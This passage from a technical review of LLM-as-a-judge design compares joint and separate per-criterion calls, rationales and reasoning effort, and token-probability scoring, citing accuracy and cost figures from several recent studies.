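When a judge's verdicts are correlated, it can also get a whole rubric right more often without being more accurate on each criterion. A judge that is right 70% of the time gets three independent verdicts all right in 34% of cases. If its three verdicts were always right or wrong together, it would get all three right in 70% of cases. When o4-mini judged all criteria in one call on open-ended tasks, its accuracy on single criteria fell by 0.9 points, but the share of pairs on which it got every criterion right rose from 32.8% to 36.8%.

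Several of these differences are small in absolute terms. On the reasoning tasks, GPT-5 got every criterion right for three more of the 126 pairs in joint calls than in separate calls. Joint calls also probably do less harm in ordinary use than on the benchmark, because good answers are often good in several ways at once. In those cases, a tendency to give similar verdicts across criteria reduces accuracy only slightly and can even improve it.

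### Separation combined with rationales

Mikhailov and colleagues tested joint and separate calls, each with and without rationales, on 2,205 comparisons in seven languages. In joint calls without rationales, the judges' macro-F1 averaged 38.3 out of 100. The table shows how much each design change raised or lowered that average.

| Change | Effect on macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Separating the criteria, without rationales | −0.2 |
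| Separating the criteria, with rationales | −3.0 |
| Adding rationales to joint calls | +1.4 |
| Adding rationales to separate calls | −1.5 |

Judging the criteria in separate calls rather than in one made almost no difference on average when the judges gave no rationales. When they gave rationales, all twelve scored lower with separate calls. Separate calls with rationales, the most expensive of the four designs, therefore had the lowest average score.

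The gain of 1.4 points from rationales in joint calls comes from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-4-mini, the three small models that most often failed to return a verdict the software could read. They gained 7.0 points on average, and their share of readable verdicts rose by 10.9 percentage points. The overall average of 1.4 implies that the other nine judges lost about half a point on average, and six of them scored lower. A designer whose judge already fills in the form correctly has no reason to expect that gain.

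The small models' formatting may also account for part of the 3.0-point gap, because those models' gain raised the score of the joint design with rationales. But formatting cannot explain the loss from rationales in separate calls, which was between 1.4 and 2.0 points in every subset of judges the researchers tried, including subsets without the models that often returned unreadable verdicts.

Adding rationales to separate calls lowered macro-F1 by 4.6 points on truthfulness, 1.7 on safety and 1.3 on relevance, and hardly changed it on naturalness and overall quality. The drop may be largest on truthfulness because a judge that has to write about truthfulness alone reports a difference even when the two answers are equally truthful. The annotators called 72% of the truthfulness comparisons ties, and LLM judges call ties far less often than people do. The experiment did not test this explanation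 directly.

The judges also wrote more about each criterion in separate calls, averaging 65 words compared with 33 in a single call. The longer rationales covered slightly more of the human annotators' reasons, but those reasons supported a smaller share of the text. Most of the extra text therefore did not add points that the annotators had made.

These results have several weaknesses:

- A single annotator labelled each comparison. Random errors in the labels would not make all twelve judges score lower in the same design, but a shared bias could. If the annotators and the judges in joint calls both let a general impression colour every criterion, the labels would favour joint calls.
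- The result for safety rests on few cases. Annotators preferred one answer on safety in only 5.4% of comparisons, or about 120 cases across seven languages, yet those cases determine two of the three F1 scores that make up the average.
- The researchers chose the prompt wording for each language by its results in joint calls without rationales, on the same comparisons they used for the final scores. This gives that design a small advantage, possibly larger than the 0.2 points by which it beat separate calls.
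- They collected one reply per request, so they could not measure how much the scores would vary if they ran the experiment again.
- The judges are old. The newest, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2025, and several are much weaker than the cheapest models that a designer would choose now.

### Accuracy with three current judges

The most recent evidence comes from Rao and Callison-Burch, who ran GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with both joint and separate calls (the previous section gives the costs). They compared the accuracy of the two methods for each judge across nine panels, for a total of 27 comparisons. Joint calls were more accurate in 13, separate calls were more accurate in 11, and three were exact ties. In 16 of the 27, the researchers could rule out a difference of more than five points. Only four differences were statistically significant,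 even before correcting for the number of tests.

| Judge | What it graded | Accuracy, separate calls | Change in joint calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | Learners' essays | 14.1% | +5.9 |
| Gemini | Learners' essays | 29.8% | +6.1 |
| Luna | Long answers to Reddit questions | 71.6% | −5.3 |
| Gemini | Assistant replies | 54.6% | −4.5 |

With 27 tests, one or two would look significant by chance. After correction for multiple testing, the two gains on essays remain significant, and Luna's loss remains significant under one of the two correction methods.

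The essays are unusual because all three judges scored them much more harshly than the human raters did. Luna's scores averaged 1.28 levels too low in separate calls and 1.05 in joint calls. It still matched the human score on only a fifth of the criteria. A judge that is too harsh can become more accurate by becoming more lenient, without getting better at telling good essays from bad ones.

Luna's accuracy also rose on some qualities of the essays and fell on others. It fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion, but rose from 13.2% to 30.6% on syntax and from 12.0% to 26.0% on vocabulary. This is consistent with a halo effect that pulled the scores for different qualities closer together, which happened to help because most of them had been too low. But a change in how strictly Luna applied each criterion could produce the same figures.

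The essays account for almost a third of the verdicts, so they strongly affect the overall averages. In the table below, the second and third columns show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from separate to joint calls. The last two columns show how many verdicts changed between the two designs, and how many changed when the same joint request was sent twice for a sample of 106 outputs.

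| Judge | All nine panels | Without essays (95% interval) | Verdicts changed by switching | Verdicts changed by resending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | +1.5 | −0.5 (−1.9 to +0.8) | 24.3% | 13.8% |
| Gemini | +1.4 | −0.7 (−1.6 to +0.3) | 11.6% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek | +0.3 | +1.2 (−0.1 to +2.5) | 22.6% | 12.1% |

With the essays excluded, the data show no clear difference between separate calls and a single call for any of the judges, and they rule out an average effect of more than about 2.5 points in either direction. Paying for separate calls with one of these models probably won't improve accuracy much.

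But switching designs changed more individual verdicts than random variation can explain. On the sample of 106 outputs, it changed more verdicts than resending the same calls did, by 9.5 percentage points for Luna, 3.5 for Gemini and 10.3 for DeepSeek. Accuracy barely moved because about as many verdicts became right as became wrong. A team that switches designs between two versions of its product can therefore mistake a change in the judge for a change in the product, especially on a single criterion or a small set of outputs.

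All these calls asked for an explanation with each verdict, but separate calls did not produce the consistent loss that Mikhailov and colleagues found when they combined them with rationales. The difference could have several causes, because the newer judges also reasoned by default and mostly scored single outputs instead of comparing two. The finding that separate calls and rationales work badly together may not apply to current models.

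### Rewriting a rubric into smaller parts

In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) recommend putting the full rubric in one prompt. They found that this "single rubric" method cut error by 9 to 25 percentage points, and that "criteria decomposition" did consistently worse. Neither finding helps much in choosing between joint and separate calls.

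The report measures error as the average distance between the judge's score and the experts' score, as a percentage of the scale. The 9 to 25 points are the difference in error between five LLM judges and weaker models given the same kind of prompt. On TwistDNA, a test in which AI agents try to order DNA sequences, the weaker model was GPT-4.1 nano. On HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests, it was Prometheus 1, an older open model trained for grading. So the figures show the advantage of a better model, and the report attributes the gap with Prometheus mainly to its older base model.

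"Decomposition" in the report also involved changing the rubric's criteria, as well as splitting them across calls. OpenAI's o4-mini turned the original rubric into a tree of new criteria and subcriteria, and an algorithm then set their weights to minimise the error on 85 synthetic examples. The tree had two criteria for school essays and three for HarmBench, each with three subcriteria. The judge's total score was therefore based on different questions and weights from those the experts had used.

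This did worse than the original rubric for all five judges on both benchmarks, though with GPT-4.1 on the essays the two methods were practically equal. Averaged over the judges, error rose from 12.9% to 15.6% on the essays and from 11.9% to 25.7% on HarmBench. Decomposition may suit HarmBench badly because the judge has nearly a single question to answer, whether the model complied, and a refusal should score zero whatever its other qualities. The researchers also suspect that the weights fitted the synthetic examples too closely. A model's rewrite of a rubric that experts have already used can make the judge less accurate, so it needs checking against human labels.

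The "list-of-items" method, another of the five in the report, is closer to separate calls. The judge answers yes or no for one item of the experts' list per call, and the software adds up the results. The researchers compared this method with a single call on TwistDNA and on BioTAQ, a set of 48 biology questions with 1 to 22 items each.

| Judge | BioTAQ error, one call | BioTAQ error, call per item | TwistDNA error, one call | TwistDNA error, call per item |
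|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 15.5% | 6.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5% | 14.8% | 10.5% | 13.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 14.6% | 4.5% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 14.4% | 3.8% | 8.6% |

On BioTAQ, separate calls reduced error for the three smaller models and increased it for the two larger ones. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models have trouble with many criteria in one prompt. That is plausible, but with only 48 questions, the confidence intervals overlap for every model, and only Haiku's improvement is large. On TwistDNA, separate calls were worse for all five models.

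In the single call, the judge returned only a total, so it had to weigh up to 22 items without writing down a verdict on each. A joint call that returned a verdict for every item might have helped the small models as much as separate calls did, at lower cost. The report did not test that design or any reasoning models.

### Conflicting advice

Practitioners have drawn opposite conclusions from this evidence or from their own experience. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch use a separate call for each criterion by default, citing earlier work on halo effects and on judges that confuse one criterion with another. When they later compared the two designs, separate calls did not consistently improve accuracy. Dev and colleagues recommend the single prompt by default, and suggest the list-of-items method for small models or long lists if the designer first checks it against the single prompt.

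According to secondary accounts, Anthropic preferred one judge with one prompt in June 2025, but one judge for each dimension of quality in January 2026. Even if both accounts are accurate, what a company prefers for its own systems is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

Some of the disagreement comes from different aims. The RAND researchers wanted one total score that matched the experts' score. *Autorubric* is for people who also want to know how an output did on each criterion. Joint calls tend to make verdicts alike, which is a more serious fault for that purpose.

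A team can test both designs on its own labelled outputs, but a small test can detect only a large difference, such as GPT-4o's loss of accuracy in joint calls. On the two panels with binary criteria, about 12% of Luna's verdicts changed when the design changed. At that rate, a test on 200 verdicts measures the difference in accuracy only to within about five percentage points. Measuring it to within two points requires more than 1,100 labelled verdicts, and somewhat more if many of them concern the same outputs.

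### Diagnosis and retries

Joint and separate calls both return a verdict on every criterion, so a team can check the judge's accuracy on each one, which it can't do if the judge returns only a total score. Rao and Callison-Burch give an example in which Gemini 3 Flash judged chatbot replies. On response length, the judge matched the reference label 81% of the time, but it identified 70% of the replies that were too short and only 14% of those that were too long. A team with that result knows which instruction to rewrite and can ignore the judge's verdicts on long replies until it has done so.

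Separate calls make it easier to fix a single criterion. If the team rewrites one criterion in a joint prompt, the verdicts on the others may change too, because the prompt is different and earlier verdicts affect later ones. The team then has to recheck the whole rubric. With separate calls, it can rewrite, add or remove a criterion without rerunning the others. It can also use a better model for a difficult criterion and a cheap one for the rest.

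Developers can use the verdicts to improve the model under test as well as the judge. *Autorubric* uses the scores and explanations for each criterion as feedback for revising an AI agent's instructions, and as rewards in training. A judge that gives similar verdicts on every criterion is less useful for this, even if its average accuracy is good. In a joint call, GPT-4o missed most of the open-ended cases in which the better response depended on the criterion, so its feedback would often fail to identify what each response did well.

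Separate calls also limit how many verdicts are lost when a request fails, though the loss in a joint call depends partly on how the software reads the reply. In Rao and Callison-Burch's joint runs, DeepSeek twice left out or duplicated a verdict, and only the verdict for that criterion was lost. When a reply was cut off partway through its structured format, the software could read none of it, and all five verdicts were lost. Four other requests ran for a long time and returned nothing.

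A designer can recover some of this advantage without paying for a separate call for every criterion by judging all the criteria in one call, then asking separately about any whose verdict is missing or unreadable. The replacement verdicts then come from a different judging design than the rest. This hardly matters if only a few requests in a thousand fail, but if a small model leaves a quarter of its verdicts unreadable, the team would have to check both the joint and the separate verdicts against human labels.

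## Reasoning before the verdict

Reasoning before the verdict makes a judge more accurate mainly when the verdict depends on something the judge can check, such as a calculation or a piece of code. Reasoning also costs more than published estimates of computation suggest, because providers charge for the extra text at the higher output price. For judges that already reason, a higher effort setting has often increased the cost without improving accuracy.

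### Rationales, step-by-step prompts and reasoning models

Researchers use "reasoning" to mean three things, and a result about one may not hold for another. The first is a short rationale that the prompt requests with each verdict. The second is chain-of-thought, in which the prompt asks an ordinary model to work through the case step by step in its reply before giving the verdict. The third is the lengthy work that a reasoning model does before it answers, even when the prompt doesn't ask for it, because its developer trained it to, usually on problems with checkable answers. Some models, including the open-weight Qwen3 family, let the user switch this "thinking" on and off, so researchers can compare the same model in both modes.

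All three can change a verdict because a language model chooses each token using all the text before it, including what the judge has already written. Once the judge has written that an answer names the wrong film, "unmet" becomes more likely. Step-by-step working can also hold intermediate results, such as a running total, that the model would otherwise have to compute in a single step. A reasoning model has also learned to recheck its steps, so it can abandon a first impression that a judge writing a short rationale might only defend.

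A justification written after the verdict cannot change it. In a joint call, though, the justification for the first verdict comes before the second verdict and can influence it. With a reasoning model, the order of the visible reply probably matters less, because the hidden reasoning comes before all of it.

Whether a judge model writes its reasons before or after its score can change the score substantially. In an early experiment from *LLM as a Scorer* (2024), GPT-4 scored 25 sets of dialogues that contained faults such as repetition or contradiction. In one reply format, the average score was 5.34 when the model wrote its reasons first and 3.26 when it wrote the score first, although the reasons were similar. The difference does not show which score was more accurate, but the lower one may have been, since every set had at least one fault.

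Writing the reasons first can also add noise. In *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* (2025), an essay scorer trained to write the score before the rationale gave more stable scores than a version that wrote the rationale first. By contrast, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that most general-purpose judges became less consistent, on both easy and hard comparisons, when prompted to give the verdict without an explanation. But a consistent judge can still be wrong, and in the comparison by Mikhailov and colleagues, rationales raised accuracy mainly for small models that had trouble with the reply format. The evidence for short rationales is therefore mixed, though it is stronger for trained reasoning, at least on some tasks.

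### Small judges with thinking on and off

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, as judges of response pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark in which one response in each pair is known to be better. Its four categories are ordinary chat, harder chat with subtle differences between the responses, safety, and reasoning (mathematics and code). Each judge saw every pair in both orders.

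The researchers also tried to help the judge without turning thinking on. They gave it worked examples with the right verdicts, a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or a rubric. Another method combined several of its verdicts on the same pair. The table shows the accuracy of the largest model.

| Qwen3 4B | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 79.1% |
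| Several verdicts combined | 96.1% | 61.7% | 84.5% | 77.8% | 80.0% |
| Seven examples | 94.3% | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 83.6% |
| Rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 84.0% |
| Reference answer | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 85.3% |
| Thinking | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 89.7% |

Thinking raised average accuracy by 10.5 points and required 1.82 times the baseline computation, while seven examples raised it by 4.5 points and required 8.16 times the baseline. The paper emphasises this comparison, but examples required the most computation of the alternatives. A reference answer gave more than half the benefit of thinking for 1.42 times the baseline computation, not counting the work of writing the reference.

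Nearly all the gain came from mathematics and code, where thinking added 19 points, and hard chat, where it added almost as many. It added 3.5 points on safety and one on ordinary chat. Thinking also introduced some errors. On hard chat, it corrected a wrong verdict in 22.5% of cases and made a right one wrong in 4.0%. On ordinary chat the figures were 2.7% and 1.8%, so new errors offset most of the corrections.

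On safety, the rubric beat thinking by 7.6 points. Jayarao and colleagues attribute this to the rubric stating the policy that determines whether a refusal is right. That is a good reason to write the policy into the prompt, but the size of the advantage is misleading. The researchers wrote a separate rubric for each subset of the benchmark, and in the one for dangerous requests they told the judge that refusing was correct. A judge in ordinary use would first have to work out whether a request called for a refusal. They also report no result for thinking and a rubric together, the combination a team with a written policy would probably want.

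Thinking made the 4B judge harder to mislead. When the researchers reversed the order of the responses, it kept its verdict 91.3% of the time with thinking and 83.4% without. When they padded the worse response with extra words, its consistency was 83.5% with thinking and 73.9% without. Thinking also raised average accuracy from 75.6% to 84.5% on a sample from a 23-language version of the benchmark, again mostly on reasoning and hard chat.

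### Why computation is not price

The figure of 1.82 counts arithmetic operations, and reading a token takes about as many of these as writing one. A customer who buys tokens from a provider will see a larger increase. Consider an invented case with a 1,000-token prompt, in which a direct judge writes 10 tokens and a reasoning judge writes 838:

| | Direct | Reasoning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total tokens | 1,010 | 1,838 | 1.82 |
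| Cost, if output costs six times as much as input | 1,060 | 6,028 | 5.7 |
| Tokens written one after another | 10 | 838 | 84 |

The unit of cost is the price of one input token. At 100 tokens a second, generating the reasoning and verdict takes 8.4 seconds, compared with 0.1 seconds for a direct verdict. Caching reduces the cost of both methods but increases the ratio between them, because it lowers only the price of input. If half the prompt came from a cache at a tenth of the price, reasoning first would cost 9.1 times as much as a direct verdict.

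In the Qwen3 experiment the increase would have been smaller, because the judge wrote some text even without thinking. The computation estimates that Jayarao and colleagues give for the 4B model imply that thinking multiplied its output by about five. The estimates have a flaw, since they put the computation for reading the prompt at the same value for all three model sizes, but the ratios within one model are still usable. Treating computation as proportional to tokens, and again pricing output at six times input, gives these approximate bills:

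| Added to the 4B judge | Accuracy gain | Computation | Approximate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 10.5 points | × 1.8 | × 3.5 |
| Seven examples | 4.5 points | × 8.2 | × 4.8 |
| Seven examples, cached | 4.5 points | – | × 1.6 |
| Reference answer | 6.2 points | × 1.4 | × 1.3 |
| Rubric | 4.9 points | × 1.3 | × 1.2 |

If every prompt opens with the same seven examples, the provider can cache them, and they then cost less than half as much as thinking. For a customer with a working cache, ranking the two by price therefore reverses the paper's ranking by computation. Thinking still gives the largest gain, but a rubric or an existing reference answer is cheaper to try first.

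### When reasoning verifies, repeats or distracts

In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on three benchmarks: RewardBench, its successor RewardBench 2, and JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions in coding, mathematics, logic and college-level knowledge. They ran Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, each with reasoning on and off. Even with reasoning off, the prompt called for a short explanation before the verdict, so the experiment measures what trained reasoning adds to that explanation.

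On all three benchmarks, reasoning improved accuracy the most relative to its cost in mathematics and coding. On safety and knowledge questions, it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. One likely reason is that developers reward these models for solving problems with checkable answers and rarely for judging, so their problem-solving skill helps most when judging an answer is like solving the problem.

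Zhang and colleagues illustrate the pattern with three comparisons.

In a mathematics problem, the answer depended on how many times 7 divides the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. Seven multiples of 7 contribute one factor each, and 49 contributes a second factor, so the answer is 8. Response B had miscounted the contribution of 49. The direct judge chose B because B's explanations were more detailed. The reasoning judge did the calculation, found the error and chose A.

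In the second comparison, one response attributed the red colour of Mars to iron oxide and the other to copper oxide. Both judges chose the iron oxide response. The direct judge's short explanation identified the mistake, so the longer reasoning only repeated it and cost more.

The third was a multiple-choice question about testing a patient's vibration sense with a tuning fork. The direct judge correctly chose Response B, which answered D. The reasoning judge considered the fork's frequency and which arm to test, concluded that the answer was I, and chose Response A. Zhang and colleagues attribute the error to irrelevant considerations, though a lack of knowledge could equally explain it. A judge can redo a sum by writing out the steps, but if it lacks a medical fact, more writing may only make it more confident in a wrong guess. The direct judge was not well informed either, since it preferred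 B partly for being more detailed, the same reason that had misled it on the mathematics problem.

A few chosen cases cannot show how often each pattern occurs, but they suggest that reasoning is more likely to help when a criterion gives the judge something to work out. "The total is correct" and "the function handles an empty list" do this much more than "the tone is warm". Checking "the drug dose is right" depends on whether the judge knows the dose or can find it in the prompt, so a reference answer may help more than longer reasoning.

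Training a judge to reason does not always improve its judgments, even on reasoning tasks. Xiong and colleagues found that fine-tuning open models for reasoning did not improve their judgments of responses to mathematics and puzzle questions about images. It also made the models worse at noticing when one response was better on one criterion but worse on another.

### Do stronger judges gain less?

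Even without reasoning, a strong judge makes fewer mistakes than a weak one, so it has less room to improve. The overall results from Zhang and colleagues only partly fit this expectation. The last column gives token use with reasoning as a multiple of token use without it.

| Judge | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, reasoning | Gain | Share of errors removed | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 70.0% | 78.4% | 8.3 points | 28% | × 19 |
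| Qwen3 4B | 82.0% | 86.5% | 4.5 points | 25% | × 6.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 82.2% | 87.9% | 5.7 points | 32% | × 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% | 79.9% | 12.6 points | 39% | × 4.1 |

The smallest Qwen3 model gained the most points from reasoning, but reasoning removed roughly the same share of errors at every size. The Llama result is harder to interpret because the reasoning judge in that pair is a separate model that DeepSeek trained further, and the extra training may account for some of the difference.

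In the RewardBench experiment by Jayarao and colleagues, the average gain hardly varied with model size (10.1 points for the 0.6B model, 10.3 for the 1.7B and 10.5 for the 4B), but its sources differed between models.

| Gain from thinking, in points | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 19.1 | 6.6 | 1.0 |
| Hard chat | 2.1 | 13.5 | 18.7 |
| Safety | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| Reasoning | 18.8 | 21.1 | 19.0 |

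On ordinary chat, the gain from thinking shrank as the models improved, because the 4B model was already right 95% of the time. The gain grew on hard chat, where the smallest model stayed below 50%, worse than guessing, with or without thinking, so the task was too hard for it. Reasoning seems to help most with cases slightly too hard for the judge to decide without it. As models improve, those cases become harder, so a strong judge may need reasoning for a difficult proof but not for the comparisons a small model found difficult.

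Training a judge can also be an alternative to having it reason. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 judges to reproduce the verdicts of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Before training, the 8B judge matched the larger model on 79.8% of comparisons when it answered directly and 85.0% when it reasoned. After training on preference data, the figures were 90.0% and 94.8%. Training therefore helped the direct judge about twice as much as reasoning did, without adding text to generate for each verdict. Reasoning still improved the trained judge by nearly five points. The labels came from a reasoning model rather than from people, which may favour judges that reason in the same way.

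A written rubric, like reasoning, helps a judge most when it has not already learned what to look for. In the same study, the 14B judge received a rubric that gpt-oss-120b had written for each request. Before training, the rubric raised the judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b from 41.7 to 60.9 (Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100) when the judge scored single outputs without reasoning. After training, the rubric raised agreement only from 87.8 to 89.7.

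### How much reasoning is enough

Most current reasoning models let users choose an effort level instead of just turning reasoning on or off. Liu, Yu and colleagues measured the effect of longer reasoning by training three versions of the 8B judge on reasoning that gpt-oss-120b produced at low, medium and high effort.

| Effort | Average reasoning tokens | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
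| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

The first 157 additional tokens raised agreement by 6.1 points, and the next 781 raised it by only 3.4. The trained 14B judge, answering directly, scored 87.8, higher than the 8B judge with 200 tokens of reasoning. The gains at higher effort may be larger here than they would be with human labels, because the reference verdicts came from gpt-oss-120b at high effort.

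More reasoning effort can also make a judge less accurate. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Scalable Test Coverage Evaluation* (2025) tested judges that rated how thoroughly software tests covered what they were meant to check. The table gives the average error on a 100-point scale, with the cost per 1,000 evaluations in brackets.

| Judge | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.7 ($23.57) | 6.6 ($46.62) | 6.2 ($78.96) |
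| GPT-5 Nano | 9.7 ($0.74) | 14.4 ($2.11) | 17.0 ($4.66) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.0 ($0.75) | 15.3 ($0.84) | 15.8 ($1.06) |

Raising reasoning effort from low to high improved GPT-5's accuracy by 1.5 points and more than tripled its cost. The same change made GPT-5 Nano, a much smaller model, far less accurate and six times as expensive. These results are the opposite of what we would expect if stronger judges gained least from extra reasoning. At low effort, Nano came within about two points of GPT-5 at a thirtieth of the price, so a team that tested Nano only at high effort would have rejected the model because of its effort setting.

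These models date from 2025. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* has the largest test of reasoning effort on current judges. Rao and Callison-Burch repeated their 5,003 separate calls at high effort. Luna and Gemini had used medium effort by default in the ordinary runs, and the researchers ran DeepSeek an extra time at medium.

| Medium to high effort | Reasoning tokens per verdict | Cost | Running time | Accuracy, in points (95% interval) |
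|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100 → 178 | +25% | +44% | 0.0 (−0.9 to +0.8) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 596 → 1,775 | +108% | +254% | +0.5 (−0.1 to +1.2) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 631 → 920 | +33% | not measured | about +0.3 |

DeepSeek's default effort lay somewhere between medium and high. Compared with that default, the researchers found that accuracy was 0.7 points lower at medium and 0.4 points lower at high. The table gives the difference between these two figures.

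Across the nine panels and three judges, accuracy was higher than in the default run in 12 comparisons and lower in 15. Only one difference, Gemini's 2.5-point gain on the learners' essays, remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Without the essays, Gemini's overall accuracy fell slightly. Its high-effort run cost an extra $22 and took 56 minutes instead of 16.

Extra reasoning changed Luna's verdicts about as often as rerunning the original requests did. On the sample of 106 outputs, its verdicts matched those of the original run 83.7% of the time at high effort and 83.6% of the time on a repeat. Gemini changed its verdicts three percentage points more often at high effort than on a repeat, but the changes were not consistently for the better.

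On most of these panels, judges rate qualities such as how engaging a reply is, and the correct verdict is whatever the human raters decided. Examining an output for longer cannot reveal that a judge is stricter than those raters were. At high effort, all three judges still scored outputs lower on average than people did on six of the seven panels with ordered scales. Accuracy on the chemistry answers changed by only −0.6 to +1.5 points, even though they look more like a task for reasoning. Judges on that panel check whether an answer contains particular points listed in a rubric, so the experts who wrote the rubric had already worked out most of the chemistry.

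The experiment compares different amounts of reasoning, but none of the three judges ran with reasoning off. It therefore doesn't show how much accuracy Luna gains from its first 100 tokens, which could help a good deal even though the next 78 do not.

Spending the money on a more expensive model did not reliably improve accuracy either. Rao and Callison-Burch repeated the separate calls with a higher-priced model from each company. GPT-5.6 Terra cost eight times as much as Luna and was 2.1 points more accurate, but only 0.5 points without the essays. DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 3.5 times the list price of its cheaper counterpart, gained 3.4 points, or 1.5 without the essays. Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model than Gemini 3.8 Flash, cost three times as much and was 1.8 points less accurate, so a higher price does not always mean a stronger model.

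High reasoning effort did not improve a judge's measured accuracy in one test on mathematical proofs, where it should help more because the judge has to follow an argument and find the step that fails. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, had models grade 200 attempts at olympiad problems and compared their pass or fail decisions with those of human experts. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the experts on 84.0% of the proofs at both its default setting and high reasoning, while the cost rose from $7.07 to $28.61. Grayzel ran each setting once, and a difference of a few points could go undetected in a sample of 200.

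One possible explanation is that the judge received a correct solution with each problem, so it could compare the two arguments instead of finding the proof itself and had less need for extra reasoning. But more effort made a large difference to GPT-OSS-120B under the same conditions, and this was the model that became less accurate with more effort when judging software tests. The value of an effort level therefore depends on the combination of model and task, so a ranking of settings from someone else's benchmark is a poor guide.

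A team can cheaply find out how much reasoning effort its judge needs by running the same labelled outputs at each effort level, starting from the lowest. It should run at least one level twice, because some verdicts will change even at the same level, and a difference between levels means little unless it is larger than the difference between repeats. The team should also check accuracy on individual criteria. If it judges each criterion in a separate call, it can pay for high effort on a criterion that involves calculation and use low effort for the rest.

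Outside judging, a simpler way to save money is to start at the lowest effort level and move up only after a verified failure. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) tested effort levels on reasoning problems and long agent tasks. This approach matched or beat always using the highest level, and it cost less for most of the commercial models. Higher effort often raised overall accuracy but frequently failed on tasks that lower effort had solved. On easy tasks that every level solved, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. The approach works when a program can run the code or check the answer. An LLM judge usually has no such check, so it needs some other sign that a quick verdict is doubtful. The obvious candidate is the probability the model assigned to its verdict, but long reasoning can push that probability close to 1 whether the verdict is right or wrong.

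## Scores read from token probabilities

Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could write. A judge that answers "4" on a five-point scale may have given the 4 a probability of 99% or 45%, and the reply alone doesn't show which. A token-probability score uses the probabilities instead of the written digit. It costs about as much as a verdict without reasoning and usually matches human preferences better, but it works less well when the judge reasons before scoring.

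### From probabilities to a score

Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, followed the procedure that *G-EVAL* introduced. Their prompt contained a criterion, a description of each of five levels and the summary to be graded, and it stopped where the score belonged. At that position they read the model's values for the tokens "1" to "5", ignored every other token, and rescaled the five so that they added up to 1. Multiplying each score by its probability and adding the results gives the mean:

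mean = Σ s·p(s), where p(s) = q(s) ÷ [q(1) + … + q(5)]

Here q(s) is the probability the model gave to the score s before rescaling. In this invented example, a judge grades two answers.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Other tokens | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A, as read | 0 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.20 | |
| Answer A, rescaled | 0 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.10 | | 3.65 |
| Answer B, rescaled | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 | | 4.35 |

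The most likely score is 4 for both answers, so a judge that reports only that score would rate them equal, even though B's mean is 0.7 higher. *TrustJudge* (2025) points out that very different distributions can have the same most likely score. The mean also loses some information, since a judge that puts half its probability on 3 and half on 5 has the same mean, 4.0, as one that puts all of it on 4.

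For a yes-or-no criterion, the score is the probability of "yes". *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all tokens that count as yes and divides the sum by the total probability of the yes and no tokens. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.50, "yes" 0.10 and "No" 0.15, the score is 0.60 ÷ 0.75, or 0.80.

A designer can easily read the probabilities at the wrong position in the reply. In one experiment in *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), the judge had to answer with one of four letters, but the letter was not always the first token. Where the letter did appear, the next most probable tokens were punctuation marks and word fragments, and the other three letters had probabilities below one in ten billion. A designer should therefore check how much probability the permitted tokens have before rescaling. If they have very little, rescaling can turn noise into what looks like a confident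 score.

Software can also read the probabilities in a joint call, at the position of each verdict, though earlier verdicts influence these probabilities too.

### The mean against the likeliest score

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two ways of extracting a score. They used GPT-4o and three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Prometheus 2 7B) as judges. They tested them on 2,985 response pairs from RewardBench and on 1,132 MT-Bench pairs for which the human raters were unanimous. The judges scored each response from 1 to 9 in its own prompt, scored both in one prompt, or named the better one. They did each of these with and without first writing a brief explanation. A correct choice earned one point and a tie half a point.

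The mean did better in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, format and test set. These are the RewardBench results when the judge scored each response in its own prompt:

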